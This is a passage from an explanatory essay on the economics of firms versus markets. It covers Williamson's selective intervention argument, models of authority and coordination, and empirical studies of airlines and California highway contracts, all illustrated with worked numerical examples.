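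Tadelis and Williamson also overstate the argument by using the word "impossibility" in a heading. The argument shows that broken promises cost the firm something, but not how much. A firm that mostly leaves a unit alone may still do better than two separate companies if those promises cost it less than haggling would cost them. Economists who model the choice between markets and firms often rule out selective intervention by assumption, which is safer where the cost of broken promises is large.

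Some firms come close to leaving their units alone. Under Warren Buffett, Berkshire Hathaway had fewer than thirty people at headquarters and let the managers of its dozens of companies run them almost as independent businesses. But Berkshire also gave few orders for its companies to adjust to one another, so it preserved their independence largely by not intervening.

### When an honest superior still does harm

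In Williamson's account, owners do damage because they may abuse their power. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) showed that a superior can do damage even if she only overrules a subordinate when she knows of a better option. They distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. A manager who signs whatever an expert puts in front of her has formal authority, but the expert has real authority because he knows the facts.

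In their model, the superior and the subordinate each spend effort learning about possible projects. If the superior learns the facts, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate learns them, he recommends his own favourite and she accepts it because it is better than doing nothing. His effort therefore benefits him only when she hasn't learned the facts herself.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chain's property manager looks for sites for new shops. His favourite site is worth 100,000 dollars to his boss nine times out of ten, and nothing otherwise. He gains the equivalent of 80,000 dollars when she accepts it. To have a chance *e* of finding it, he must make an effort equivalent to losing 50,000 × *e*² dollars. If his boss has a chance *E* of finding the best site herself, he does best by choosing *e* = 0.8 × (1 − *E*).

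| Boss's chance of finding the best site herself | Manager's chance of finding his | Average gain to the boss, before the cost of her own search |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | $72,000 |
| 25% | 60% | $65,500 |
| 50% | 40% | $68,000 |
| 75% | 20% | $79,500 |

A boss who finds the best site half the time does worse than one who never looks, because her manager halves his effort. She needs to succeed about 61% of the time before looking leaves her better off, and more often than that once she counts the effort of her own search. But the result depends on how well their interests match. If his favourite site suited her only half the time, any information she gathered without effort would leave her better off.

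A superior would like to promise not to check her subordinate's choices, but he has no reason to believe her. Aghion and Tirole concluded that it can help to give her so many subordinates that she has no time to check on each of them, and that in one sense the best organisations always keep their superiors overloaded. She could also transfer formal authority to the subordinate, so that his choice stands even when she knows of a better one. He would then usually work harder, but he would also choose some bad sites, and she couldn't stop him. This makes most sense for decisions that matter more to him than to her.

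The model makes some strong assumptions. Each person learns either everything about the projects or nothing. Some projects are so bad that an uninformed person would rather accept a recommendation than pick one at random. The subordinate doesn't respond to bonuses, though in practice a chain could pay its property manager for each successful shop and recover some of the lost effort. Finally, the superior can't take back formal authority once she has transferred it.

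### Authority on loan

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, reject the assumption that a transfer of authority is binding. Inside a firm, they argue, a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision or take back the right to make it, so formal authority stays at the top whatever the organisation chart shows.

A boss can still lend her authority to a subordinate if the two expect to keep working together. Suppose that a boss who leaves her property manager alone earns 300,000 dollars a year from his sites, while one who vetoes bad sites earns 250,000, because the manager searches less. She has promised to accept whatever he proposes, and he proposes a site that she can see will lose 200,000 dollars. If she vetoes it, she saves that amount now, but he stops trusting her promise and she earns 50,000 dollars less in every later year. At an interest rate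 of 10%, an endless loss of 50,000 a year is worth 500,000 dollars today, so she should let the bad site go ahead. If he is due to retire in three years, the veto costs her at most 150,000 dollars, so she will break her promise.

Her knowledge therefore affects how much he can trust her. If she couldn't tell good sites from bad ones, she would have to judge his proposal by the average site, which makes money, so she would have no reason to refuse it. A head office that sets up better reporting on its divisions may likewise find it harder to leave them alone, even if it never meant to interfere more.

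Baker and colleagues assume that the two people's working relationship has no fixed end date and that the subordinate can tell when the boss has broken her word. When both conditions hold, their argument weakens Tadelis and Williamson's claim that the four promises don't enforce themselves, because concern for the future can partly replace enforcement by a court. Such concern is less effective for promises about transfer prices and overheads, since a manager may never find out that head office has adjusted the accounts against him. An owner who wants the transfer of authority to be binding can sell the unit. A court will then enforce the unit's contracts, but the owner can no longer give it orders.

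## Which disturbances suit which kind of adaptation

A company usually has to decide whether to own a supplier long before it knows what will go wrong. Owning the supplier lets the company give it orders but reduces the supplier's effort, so the better choice depends on which disturbances the company expects.

Williamson's rule is that parties who can easily replace each other should adapt independently, through the market, and parties who depend on each other should adapt under common direction. He called this matching of transactions to governance structures "discriminating alignment."

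Besides doors, the washing-machine maker buys cardboard boxes, which a dozen firms could supply. If the price of pulp rises, it can switch to thinner board, and if it wants a taller box, it can ask all twelve firms for a price. A coordinator over the maker and a box plant would have nothing to do, and the plant would lose its reason to keep costs down. The door is different because only one firm has the die, so the maker and that firm must agree before either can change the design.

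Tadelis and Williamson draw transaction costs as two lines, one for the market and one for the firm, that both rise with asset specificity. When the assets are ordinary, the firm's costs are higher because it gives up strong incentives and gets nothing in return. But costs rise faster in the market, so the lines eventually cross. Near the crossing, the choice hardly matters, so the theory predicts little about moderately specialised goods. If half the companies in an industry make such a part and half buy it, that neither supports nor contradicts the theory.

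### Most purchases bring a mixture

A firm that owns a specific asset can still handle some disturbances without coordination. For example, a stamping firm whose die fits only one customer's machines can deal with a rise in the price of press lubricant by itself. *Comparative Economic Organization* (Williamson, 1991) therefore grades adjustments from strictly autonomous, through mainly autonomous and mainly coordinated, to strictly coordinated. As assets become more specific, more adjustments fall towards the coordinated end.

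A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this affects the choice. Suppose each purchase meets ten disturbances a year, and a perfect response to each would be worth 10,000 dollars. An ordinary market captures 100% of that value when the parties can respond separately and 10% when they must respond together. Common ownership captures 70% and 60%, respectively. A long-term contract with safeguards, a kind of hybrid in Williamson's terms, captures 90% and 40%.

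| Purchase | Separate responses | Joint responses | Market | Long-term contract | Common ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard screws | 10 | 0 | $100,000 | $90,000 | $70,000 |
| Slightly modified hinge | 7 | 3 | $73,000 | $75,000 | $67,000 |
| Unusual door | 4 | 6 | $46,000 | $60,000 | $64,000 |

The market is best for screws and ownership is best for the door. The long-term contract is best for the hinge, but only by 2,000 dollars, so a small loss in its ability to adapt would eliminate its advantage. Williamson thought that disturbances that were too large or too frequent could cause such a loss.

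### Small, middling and very large disturbances

Williamson sorted disturbances by size into inconsequential, consequential and highly consequential. Parties don't correct an inconsequential disturbance because doing so would cost more than the disturbance itself. Under the Nevada coal contract, for example, making a claim took staff time, and the parties absorbed any misalignment within a tolerance zone of 10 percent either way. If a new rail charge costs the power company 10,000 dollars and a claim would cost 25,000, the company is better off paying the charge.

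Long-term contracts work well for medium-sized disturbances. Williamson borrowed the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn's idea of a contract as a framework, a rough outline that the parties' real dealings vary around and that they can fall back on if those dealings break down. Both sides adjust without much regard to the exact wording, and an arbitrator helps if they can't agree.

A very large disturbance can make a contract's wording so valuable to one side that it has reason to insist on the written terms. In 1967, the aluminium producer Alcoa agreed to turn raw material supplied by Essex, a wire maker, into metal for at least sixteen years. Part of the price followed a general index of industrial prices. After the oil shock of 1973, the cost of electricity, a major input to aluminium smelting, rose much faster than the index. Alcoa expected to lose more than 60 million dollars, while Essex was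 reselling some of the metal at a large profit. Essex held to the written price, and Alcoa sued. In 1980 a federal judge rewrote the price formula, and the companies settled before the appeal was over.

The judge's decision is famous partly because few other courts have been willing to do the same. Courts do sometimes excuse a party whose circumstances have changed beyond anything it could have expected, which makes the worst outcomes less severe. Williamson saw a drawback in that too, because a party that expects to be excused has less reason to keep its promises.

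Common ownership widens the range of disturbances to which the two stages can adapt. A plant manager needs less documentation to persuade his own head office than to persuade another company's lawyers, so smaller changes become worth making. Very large disturbances don't end in court. Some disturbances, however, are so large that directing a joint response doesn't help much. If people stopped buying washing machines, the company could give its press shop any order, but it would own a die that nobody needed.

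### Why frequent disturbances are hard on long-term contracts

Williamson expected frequent enough disturbances to harm long-term contracts more than markets or firms, because both parties to a contract must consent to a change, and consent takes time. In a market, a screw buyer can change suppliers on its own, and in a firm, a manager over two plants can give an order, but two companies bound by a contract have to negotiate. If a second disturbance arrives while they are discussing the first, they may agree on a response to conditions that no longer exist.

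Suppose the washing-machine maker and its hinge supplier need six weeks to agree on a change. If a disturbance comes every six months, their arrangements are out of date about a quarter of the time, but if one comes every month, they are always out of date. The long-term contract in the table might then capture only 20% of the value of joint responses instead of 40%. Its total for the hinge would fall from 75,000 dollars to 69,000, below the market's 73,000. Since the contract was already second-best for screws and the door, it would no longer be the best arrangement for any of the three parts. Williamson thought that intermediate forms like this contract might disappear in practice when disturbances became very frequent.

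According to Williamson, disturbances that vary more in size have a similar effect because more of them are large enough to tempt someone to abandon the spirit of the agreement.

In *"Disturbances" in Transaction Cost Economics*, Foss (2007) called Williamson's discussion sketchy and puzzling. Foss took Williamson to argue that every disturbance gives an opportunist another chance to renegotiate the terms, and asked why frequency should matter if the parties can foresee the disturbances. For example, a ski resort knows that it will snow perhaps thirty times each winter, so its contract with a bus company can require two more buses after every heavy snowfall. These frequent, expected disturbances will then do less damage than a single disturbance that nobody imagined.

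This is a good objection to counting disturbances, but it does less damage to the claim about consent, because once the parties have agreed on the extra buses, the snow no longer requires anyone's consent. Williamson was concerned with cases in which the parties still have to work out a response, and a steady stream of those would overwhelm negotiators even if everyone expected them. But sensible companies that keep arguing over the same problem will write a clause about it, so contracts may adapt to frequent disturbances better than Williamson supposed.

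Foss observed that almost nobody had studied how disturbances affect the survival of intermediate forms. The closest study he found, by Yadong Luo, addressed a slightly different question. It examined whether partners in 188 foreign joint ventures in an emerging economy behaved more opportunistically when the environment was volatile. They did so where information was hard to verify and where they thought the law was hard to enforce. Industry instability is closer to Williamson's idea of frequent disturbances, and Luo expected it to increase opportunism too, but Foss's summary of the results does not include that effect. Foss also noted that Luo's other measures had no clear theoretical link to disturbances. The study therefore supports Williamson's concern about opportunism more than his claim about frequency.

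In this literature, "frequency" can also mean how often a transaction recurs, as distinct from the number of disturbances. Williamson, in *Microanalytic Business History*, lists it as one of the three features that matter, alongside uncertainty and asset specificity. A company that buys doors every week can spread the cost of specialised management over many purchases, which favours ownership. But weekly business also gives the supplier more to lose by behaving badly, which favours the market. Tadelis and Williamson leave this kind of frequency out of their analysis because its effect is ambiguous.

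### Dividing disturbances inside a firm

A large firm can also leave some disturbances to people who adapt separately and others to managers who direct other people. In the older type of large company, senior executives ran functions such as manufacturing and sales for every product, and so many routine decisions reached them that they could not keep up. In the 1920s, Du Pont and General Motors reorganised themselves into divisions, each with its own products and its own profit figures, under a general office that made decisions about investment and long-term plans. The business historian Alfred Chandler thought this succeeded mainly because it freed the most senior executives from daily operations and gave them time to plan.

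The matching rule helps explain where General Motors drew the lines between its divisions. When sales of its Frigidaire refrigerators fell, the people making Chevrolet cars had nothing to adjust, so the two divisions could respond separately. Within Chevrolet, a change to an engine affected the people designing the gearbox, so somebody had to direct both. With these divisions, most disturbances that need coordination arise within one division, whose managers know the products involved. The general office can spend its time on the few that affect the whole company, such as a shortage of money for new plants.

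Williamson thought the reform also curbed managers who pursued their department's aims at the firm's expense, since the general office could compare divisions' profits and move money to the better ones. This is a partial exception to his pessimism about selective intervention, because the divisions keep a good deal of independence even though their owner could overrule them at any time. The exception is only partial because division managers don't own the profits and the general office controls the accounts.

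### Writing a contract so that fewer changes need consent

A change in price can strain a contract much more than a change in quantity of the same size, a distinction that *Adaptation, adjudication, and private ordering* (Masten, 2021) takes from Williamson. If a power company asks for less coal because the winter is mild, the mine has little reason to suspect a trick. If the power company asks for a lower price, the mine would lose every dollar that the power company gains, and it can't easily tell whether the stated reason is true. Contracts therefore often let one party vary the quantity on its own, for example by letting a buyer take whatever it needs, but rarely or never let one party set the price.

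Price formulas avoid some arguments, but the more accurate ones can be easier to manipulate. Neither Alcoa nor Essex could influence a national index of industrial prices, but the index did not reflect how much electricity a smelter uses. A formula based on Alcoa's own costs would have tracked the disturbance closely, but it would also have given Alcoa a reason to exaggerate those costs.

The way a company charges can affect whether it needs anyone's agreement to expand or improve its service. In the nineteenth-century United States, gas and electricity companies charged for what customers used, so a company that extended its pipes or wires to a new street earned more without asking anybody. Water companies mostly charged a fixed fee for a connection and received lump sums from the city. This made sense because water was cheap to deliver, meters were expensive, and everyone's health improved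 when all households had clean water. But a private company gained little from improving the service under those terms, so it had to negotiate each improvement with the city. Masten suggests that this helped push cities to take over their waterworks. If the water companies had been paid for each unit, they could have handled much of the growth by themselves.

Asset specificity was high in all three industries, because nobody can dig up a network of pipes and sell it elsewhere. But the industries differed in whether payments gave a company reason to respond to a disturbance on its own. The matching rule therefore needs qualifying, because the need for a joint response depends partly on the terms the parties chose, as well as on how easily they could replace each other.

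### Tadelis and Williamson's model

The rule balances the losses from weak effort against the losses from adaptation that is slow or involves disputes. Tadelis and Williamson include both in a small model of a buyer and a supplier.

The supplier chooses how much effort to put into reducing its production costs. The buyer pays a fixed sum plus a share of those costs, and the supplier bears the remaining share, α. When α is 1, the supplier has a fixed-price contract and keeps every dollar it saves. When α is 0, the buyer reimburses all the costs, so the supplier gains nothing by reducing them.

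After a buyer and supplier sign a contract, a disturbance may make the design unsuitable. If another supplier can do the extra work, competition lets the buyer adapt at no special cost. If not, the buyer pays an adaptation cost. Let x be the probability of a disturbance multiplied by the probability that the buyer can't replace the supplier. If these probabilities are 60% and 50%, x is 0.3.

Part of the adaptation cost is work the supplier has to redo. The rest is haggling, which can waste money even when it doesn't change the split. Suppose two companies are dividing 10 million dollars and would get 5 million each without lawyers. If only one hires a lawyer, for 2 million, it gets 7.5 million and keeps 5.5 million. The other gets 2.5 million, but would keep 3 million if it hired a lawyer too. So both hire lawyers, and each gets 5 million but keeps 3 million.

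The main result follows from these assumptions:

1. Effort reduces production costs more when the supplier controls its own work, as it does in a market.
2. Adaptation costs less when a coordinator owns and controls both stages.
3. Adaptation costs less when the supplier bears a smaller share of its production costs, because it has less to fight over.
4. Weakening the supplier's incentives reduces adaptation costs by more under common ownership.
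5. Whoever controls production also controls adaptation, so the parties cannot use selective intervention.

As x rises, common ownership becomes more attractive relative to the market, and the best incentives become weaker. Strong incentives therefore tend to go with independence, and weak incentives with direction.

Tadelis and Williamson illustrate this with an example in which γ is 1 for hierarchy and 2 for the market. The supplier keeps a share α of any savings in production costs, and adaptation is needed with probability x. Effort *e* cuts production costs by γ × *e* and costs the supplier *e*²/2. Adaptation, when it happens, costs γ + 4α. The supplier chooses *e* = α × γ, the point where a little more effort would cost it as much as it gained. The parties anticipate this and set α to maximize their joint surplus. The best α is 1 − x in a market. Under hierarchy, it is 1 − 4x until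 x reaches a quarter, and zero after that.

Apart from a constant that both arrangements share, the market produces a surplus of 2 − 6x + 2x², and hierarchy produces −x when x is at least a quarter. A negative value means only that the surplus is below the constant.

| | Market, x = 0.3 | Hierarchy, x = 0.3 | Market, x = 0.7 | Hierarchy, x = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's share of its costs | 70% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
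| Saving in production costs | 2.80 | 0 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Cost of the supplier's effort | 0.98 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Expected adaptation cost | 1.44 | 0.30 | 2.24 | 0.70 |
| Surplus | 0.38 | −0.30 | −1.22 | −0.70 |

At x = 0.3, the market loses more to adaptation, but the supplier's savings outweigh the extra loss. At x = 0.7, the parties have weakened the supplier's incentives so much that it saves little, and they still expect adaptation to cost 2.24. The two arrangements are equally good at x = 0.5, where both yield −0.5, and the market is better whenever x is lower.

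Because x is a product, neither a high chance of disturbance nor a hard-to-replace supplier is enough by itself to justify ownership. If the chance of being stuck with the supplier is 10%, raising the chance of a disturbance from 10% to 80% raises x only from 0.01 to 0.08. If the chance of being stuck is 90%, the same increase raises x from 0.09 to 0.72, which changes the best arrangement.

Masten's earlier *The Organization of Production* (1984) fits this pattern. It examined which components a large American aerospace contractor made for itself. Masten estimated that the contractor had a 92% chance of making a component that was both complex and specialised for its own use, compared with 31% for a specialised component that was simple and under 1% for one that was neither complex nor specialised. Complexity is a rough proxy for the probability of a disturbance because it makes it harder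 to write a complete contract.

### What the result depends on

The crossing point of one half depends on the numbers in the example. If the fixed part of the market's adaptation cost were 3 instead of 2, common ownership would do better from about 0.38 upward. If the market could only use fixed-price contracts, which Tadelis and Williamson describe as the norm in markets, the market would do better only up to 0.4.

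The rule depends most on the assumptions that a supplier's effort is less effective under a coordinator than in the market, and that adaptation costs less under a coordinator. If effort were equally effective under both, hierarchy would be better whenever there was any chance of needing to adapt. If adaptation cost the same under both, the market would be better at every value of x below 1.

The ban on selective intervention matters just as much. Suppose a supplier could run production as effectively as a market supplier, with a coordinator taking over only when something had to change. With the example's numbers, this arrangement would produce 0.68 at x = 0.3 and −0.52 at x = 0.7, better than either the market or hierarchy in both cases. Tadelis and Williamson acknowledge that their version of the ban is extreme and that real contracts can give each party some areas of control. To the extent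 that those divisions hold, companies should often choose a mixture.

The assumption about weakening incentives matters least. In the example, cutting the supplier's share by ten percentage points lowers the adaptation cost by 0.4 under both arrangements, so the result appears even though ownership has no special advantage in this respect. This is reassuring because Tadelis and Williamson admit that the assumption lacks a deeper justification.

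The model also assumes that the coordinator tries to maximise joint profit. It therefore leaves out the owner who raids the press shop's accounts or invents an emergency, which Williamson thought was a serious cost of ownership. The assumption that effort is less effective under a coordinator may account for some of that cost, but a firm with a bad head office could do worse than the model implies. A long-term contract might then be better even when x is well above one half.

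### Airlines in bad weather

By one count, researchers published more than 900 empirical papers on transaction cost economics between 1980 and 2004, but they rarely observed anyone adapting. This matters because Williamson presumed an existing arrangement to be efficient if nobody could describe a better one that was worth switching to. That presumption is useful to reformers, who tend to compare real institutions with perfect ones, but using companies' choices as proof that they choose well would be circular. A better test would be to observe what happens when a disturbance arrives.

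Large American airlines hire regional airlines to fly small planes on their shorter routes. Some regionals belong to the large airline, and others are independent and work under contract. When a storm closes a runway, the large airline has to rearrange its flights within hours, and the regional's flights use the same airport.

Suppose an airline has twenty planes due to land at its hub in one hour, ten carrying 150 passengers each and ten regional planes carrying 50 each, but a storm leaves room for only ten landings. If the airline splits the landings evenly between large and small planes, 1,000 passengers arrive on time. If it gives them all to the large planes, 1,500 do. But an independent regional airline paid for each completed flight would then lose all ten of its landings, and its pilots and planes may be due to fly elsewhere afterwards, perhaps for another airline. The regional's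 contract with the hub airline can't list the right response to every storm, and there is no time to negotiate a response during the storm.

In *Adaptation and Vertical Integration in the Airline Industry* (2009), Silke Forbes and Mara Lederman compared routes where large airlines used regional airlines they owned with routes where they used independent ones. Owned regional airlines were more common on routes with more bad weather and on routes more closely tied to the rest of the large airline's network, where a late flight disrupts more other flights. The matching rule implies both patterns, because bad weather causes disturbances and network connections make a joint response more valuable.

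Their next paper, *Does Vertical Integration Affect Firm Performance?* (2010), comes closer to observing adaptation. It tested whether large airlines' own flights had fewer delays and cancellations at airports where they owned the regional airline that served them. Measuring the large airline's flights was clever because a regional's punctuality could depend on its planes or crews for reasons unrelated to ownership. Airlines that owned their regionals performed better than airlines that did not, at the same airport on the same day, and the advantage grew in bad weather and when the airport was congested.

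Airlines that own their regional carriers may perform better simply because they are better run. If so, they should also do better in good weather, and to some extent they did. Better management is a weaker explanation for their larger advantage in storms, though well-run airlines may also be especially good at handling storms. Forbes and Lederman allowed for the possibility that airlines choose ownership where it suits them, but statistical corrections for this depend on assumptions that are hard to check. The study still deserves more weight than many studies that only record who owns what, because it measures how well firms perform when something goes wrong.

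Owning a regional airline also has a drawback. Regional airlines are useful to the large ones partly because they pay their crews less, and crews who work for a subsidiary have good reason to ask for the parent's wages. In 2001, pilots at Comair, a regional airline owned by Delta, went on strike for 89 days to get pay and conditions closer to those at the large airlines. An airline that flies mostly in good weather may reasonably prefer an independent partner.

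### The cost of changes in highway contracts

The airline studies don't estimate the cost of adaptation. Patrick Bajari, Stephanie Houghton and Steven Tadelis tried to do so in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (2014), using highway paving contracts in California. The state's engineers list the materials and work they expect a job to need and estimate the quantity of each. Contractors bid a unit price for every item, and the lowest total wins. If the crew then finds soft ground or a drain that isn't on the drawings, the state and the contractor have to agree on changes and on payment for them.

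Nobody records the cost of the resulting delays and arguments, so the researchers inferred it from the bids. Suppose contractors expect the state to pay 200,000 dollars for changes to a job, and expect the extra work to cost them 150,000. Competition should then push their bids down by about the 50,000 profit. If bids are instead 100,000 dollars higher than they would be without the changes, the contractors must expect another 150,000 in costs that the payments don't cover, such as idle crews or managers' time spent arguing over invoices.

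Bids did respond in this way. Bajari and colleagues estimated that adaptation costs made up 7.5 to 14 percent of the winning bid, or $225,000 to $420,000 on a $3 million job. These costs were much larger than the extra profit contractors made from having few rivals or from knowing their own costs better than others did, which are the problems auction economists have mostly worried about. Contractors passed the adaptation costs on to the state, which paid them even when no dispute reached a court.

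The estimate depends on how well the researchers modeled bidding. A contractor may bid a high unit price for an item if it thinks the engineers have underestimated the quantity, and the researchers had to separate such strategies from real costs. They also had to infer contractors' expectations at the time of bidding from what happened later.

Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show that the state should pave its own roads. A state road crew would avoid the haggling but still lose time to soft ground and missing drains, and the state would give up the competitive bidding that keeps down the price of ordinary work. Tadelis and Williamson note that studies rarely measure how much the costs of each arrangement vary between transactions, and the highway study covers only one arrangement. It does suggest that the state could save money by spending more on surveys and drawings before it asks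 for bids, since a drain that appears on the drawings needs no renegotiation.

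## Who knows what: local knowledge against knowledge of the whole

Tadelis and Williamson's model assumes that a joint change costs less when a coordinator directs it, but it doesn't cover whether the coordinator knows which change to order. A coordinator usually knows more about the whole than the people it directs, and less about each part. An airline's operations centre can see that only ten landing slots remain, for example, but each pilot knows how much fuel his own plane has. Hayek used planners' limited local knowledge as an argument against central planning. Later economists built models that leave out haggling and courts and compare arrangements only by what people know and what they tell each other.

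### Two ways to choose the wrong drum

Suppose the washing-machine maker sells through a German division and a Japanese division, and each chooses the drum size for its own machines. A drum that doesn't suit local buyers loses sales. But if the two drums differ, the company has to make two sets of parts. So a manager who tailors his drum to his own market may choose one that doesn't match the other division's.

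This year German buyers want a drum 10 litres larger than the standard one, and Japanese buyers want one 8 litres larger. Each manager knows only his own market. The German manager would like to add the full 10 litres, but as far as he knows the Japanese drum will stay at the standard size, so he adds only 5 to keep the two drums similar. The Japanese manager reasons the same way and adds 4. Someone who knew both markets could have enlarged both drums by about 9 litres, which would have pleased buyers in both countries and used almost the same parts.

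But a head office that wrongly believed German buyers wanted only 2 extra litres would have done badly too, and its mistake would have affected both drums.

### A worked illustration

The following illustration does not come from a published source, though it has the same general form as the models below. Let θ1 be the change in drum size that would suit German buyers best, and θ2 the change that would suit Japanese buyers best. The changes that the company makes are d1 and d2, and its loss is

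(d1 − θ1)² + (d2 − θ2)² + δ(d1 − d2)²

The first two terms measure how badly each drum fits its market, and the last measures how badly the drums fit each other. The coordination need, δ, is the weight on that last mismatch. When δ is 4, a gap between the two drums adds four times as much to the loss as an equal gap between one drum and its market. θ1 and θ2 are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, so a manager can't work out the other market's needs from those of his own market. Both managers want to minimise the company's total loss.

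If the divisions act alone, the German manager expects the Japanese drum to be the standard size on average, so he does best by choosing d1 = θ1/(1 + δ). The Japanese manager likewise chooses d2 = θ2/(1 + δ). The average loss is then 2δ²/(1 + δ)² from poor fit with the markets and 2δ/(1 + δ)² from mismatch between the drums, for a total of 2δ/(1 + δ).

A coordinator who chooses both drums has only an estimate of each market. Let V be the variance of the error in each estimate, so that V is 0 if she knows the market exactly and 1 if she knows nothing about it. Her errors add 2V to the loss. The best drum also differs between the two markets, so she has to compromise, which adds 2δ(1 − V)/(1 + 2δ). Her total loss is [2δ + 2V(1 + δ)]/(1 + 2δ), and she does better than the separate divisions only if V is below (δ/(1 + δ))².

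| | δ = 0.25 | δ = 1 | δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss when the divisions act alone | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Loss with a coordinator who knows everything (V = 0) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Loss with a well-informed coordinator (V = 0.1) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Loss with a poorly informed coordinator (V = 0.5) | 1.17 | 1.33 | 1.44 |
| The coordinator wins only if V is below | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.64 |

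When mismatch matters little, a coordinator has to know almost as much about each market as the local expert to do better than two experts who can't predict each other. When mismatch matters a great deal, she can do better than they do even if she misses more than half of the variation in each market.

The illustration understates how well the divisions can do, because in practice the managers could talk to each other. If talking leaves each of them with an error variance of W about the other's market, the coordinator needs V below W × (δ/(1 + δ))². With δ at 1 and W at 0.4, for example, she needs V below 0.1 instead of 0.25. A coordinator who knows each market only as well as the other division's manager does can never do better than the divisions, since δ/(1 + δ) is always less than 1. So whether the coordinator does better depends on how much the managers tell each other, how much they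 tell head office, and how well either side could manage without being told.

### Following the plan

A company can also make its decisions fit together without communication if everyone follows a plan. If both divisions always use the standard drum, the drums match perfectly, and the loss in the illustration is 2 whatever the value of δ. When mismatch does great harm, the divisions do nearly the same thing without a plan. At δ = 99, each manager makes only 1 percent of the change that would suit his market, and the loss is 1.98.

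*Adaptive Organizations* (Dessein and Santos, 2006) models this choice between keeping to a plan and responding to local conditions. An organisation has n tasks. The person doing each task learns something about its conditions that nobody else can see, then chooses a main action. The people on other tasks have to match that action, but when told about it, each understands the message only with probability *p*. Anyone who doesn't understand hears noise and prepares for the action they would normally expect. Everyone wants the organisation to succeed, so nobody lies.

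They illustrate the problem with a case from Kodak. Several groups designed the parts of a camera at the same time from the same basic design. The groups made changes, many of them improvements, without telling one another, and at the end the parts usually did not fit together.

In the model, an employee who has *t* of the *n* tasks should make only a fraction of the change that would best suit his own conditions. That fraction is φ/[φ + β(*n* − *t*)(1 − *p*)], where φ is the importance of fitting local conditions, β is the importance of fitting the other tasks, and *p* is the probability that other employees understand his messages. Suppose six teams each design one part of a camera, φ and β are equal, and the lens team would like a housing 10 millimetres deeper. If the other teams never understand its messages, it should ask for only 1.7 millimetres. If they understand nine times out of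 ten, it should ask for 6.7 millimetres. If the lens team designed three of the six parts and the others still understood nine times out of ten, it should ask for 7.7 millimetres, because a team can always coordinate with itself.

Organisations can respond to local conditions by improving communication or by giving each employee more of the tasks, but broad jobs give up gains from specialisation. When those gains are large, the best organisation has narrow jobs and employees who stick to the plan. On an assembly line, for instance, each worker performs a few movements in a set order, and the tasks fit together without discussion. Such an organisation ignores almost everything its workers notice. This does more harm when conditions vary more, so the best organisation then gives people broader jobs and more freedom.

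The effect of greater dependence between tasks is less obvious. An organisation might broaden its jobs so that fewer decisions need matching, or it might stop people from adapting at all, in which case narrow jobs do no harm. Dessein and Santos show that as this dependence, β, grows without limit, the organisation eventually gives every task to one person if responding to local conditions is important enough. Otherwise, everyone ends up specialised and tied to the plan. Better communication can also make jobs either broader or narrower. When people understand each other badly, an improvement may lead a rigid organisation to loosen its plan and broaden its jobs, but once they understand each other well, further improvement lets them specialise again.

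Firms tend to adopt information technology, broad jobs and employee autonomy together. This pattern fits the results but supports them only weakly, since several other explanations would also produce it.

*Rational Inattention and Organizational Focus* (Dessein, Galeotti and Santos, 2016) drops the assumption that everyone gets an equal hearing. In its model, the organisation has limited meeting time and decides whose news to spend it on. A task that gets more attention can adapt more, and a task that adapts more needs more attention. When time is short, the best organisation therefore lets a few tasks adapt and makes the others follow the plan, even if all the tasks are equally important.

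Suppose there are two tasks and mismatch matters sixteen times as much as local fit. If the tasks share the meeting time equally, each one's message fails to get through a quarter of the time. If one task takes all the time, its message fails only a sixteenth of the time, but the other's never gets through. With a variance of 1, the expected loss is 1.6 when they share the time equally and 1.44 when one takes it all. Equal sharing becomes better once there is enough meeting time.

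In both papers, people know in advance what might vary and by roughly how much. The lens team doesn't yet know how deep the housing should be, but everyone knows its depth may change. A plan looks worse when something happens that its makers didn't foresee, because it may then be wrong for every task at once.

### Divisions that talk to each other

Division managers often care more about their own division than about the company, which gives them a reason to misreport what they know. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, studied how this affects the choice between a coordinator and separate decisions. Their model has two divisions with the same kinds of loss as in the washing-machine illustration. Each manager knows his own market exactly and cares about both divisions' profits, but gives his own division's profits more weight. He can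 send a message, and nothing stops him from exaggerating. Under centralisation, both managers report to a head office that wants the highest total profit but can see neither market. Under decentralisation, they talk to each other and then decide separately.

Suppose the German manager finds that buyers want a drum 10 litres larger. He expects head office to move his drum closer to the Japanese one than he would like, so he says 12. Head office knows that he tends to exaggerate, so it can't simply believe him. In the model's equilibrium, his messages reveal only the range that contains the true figure. The ranges get wider as that figure moves further from the average, so head office learns a good deal about small changes but less about large ones.

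As mismatch becomes more costly, head office compromises more. Each manager then gains more from exaggerating, so his reports become less informative. Communication between the two managers, however, improves. A Japanese manager who badly needs matching parts will adjust his drum to whatever he hears from Germany, so the German manager has less need to exaggerate to get a response.

The table shows what their formulas imply if each manager gives his own division three times as much weight as the other. δ is the company-wide weight on mismatch, as in the illustration, and the market variances are again 1.

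| | δ = 0.25 | δ = 1 | δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance that head office can't learn | 2.2% | 5.3% | 8.2% |
| Variance that the other manager can't learn | 16.3% | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Loss when head office decides | 0.370 | 0.737 | 0.980 |
| Loss when the managers decide | 0.354 | 0.741 | 0.993 |

Head office always learns more than the other manager, but its lead shrinks toward zero as δ rises. With managers this biased, separate decisions are better when δ is 0.25, and head office is slightly better at 1 and 4. Alonso and colleagues prove that with less biased managers, who give their own division no more than 17/28 of the weight (about one and a half times as much as they give the other), separate decisions are better at every value of δ. A company can therefore do better by leaving decisions to its divisions even when it badly needs coordination.

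The losses in each column are close together. At δ = 4, the managers lose only about 1 percent more than head office does, whereas two managers who never spoke would lose 1.60. In this example, whether people talk matters much more than who decides afterwards. A company considering moving its decisions to head office might first check whether its divisions talk to each other.

General Motors seems to have done both things the model recommends. Before 1918, contracts gave its division managers a share of their own division's profits, and some acted against the company's interests. Alfred Sloan, its longtime head, later set up committees where the divisions' engineers could exchange information without giving up their authority. He tied bonuses to the whole corporation's profits as well as the division's, and thought the bonus plan did almost as much as the committees to make decentralisation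 work.

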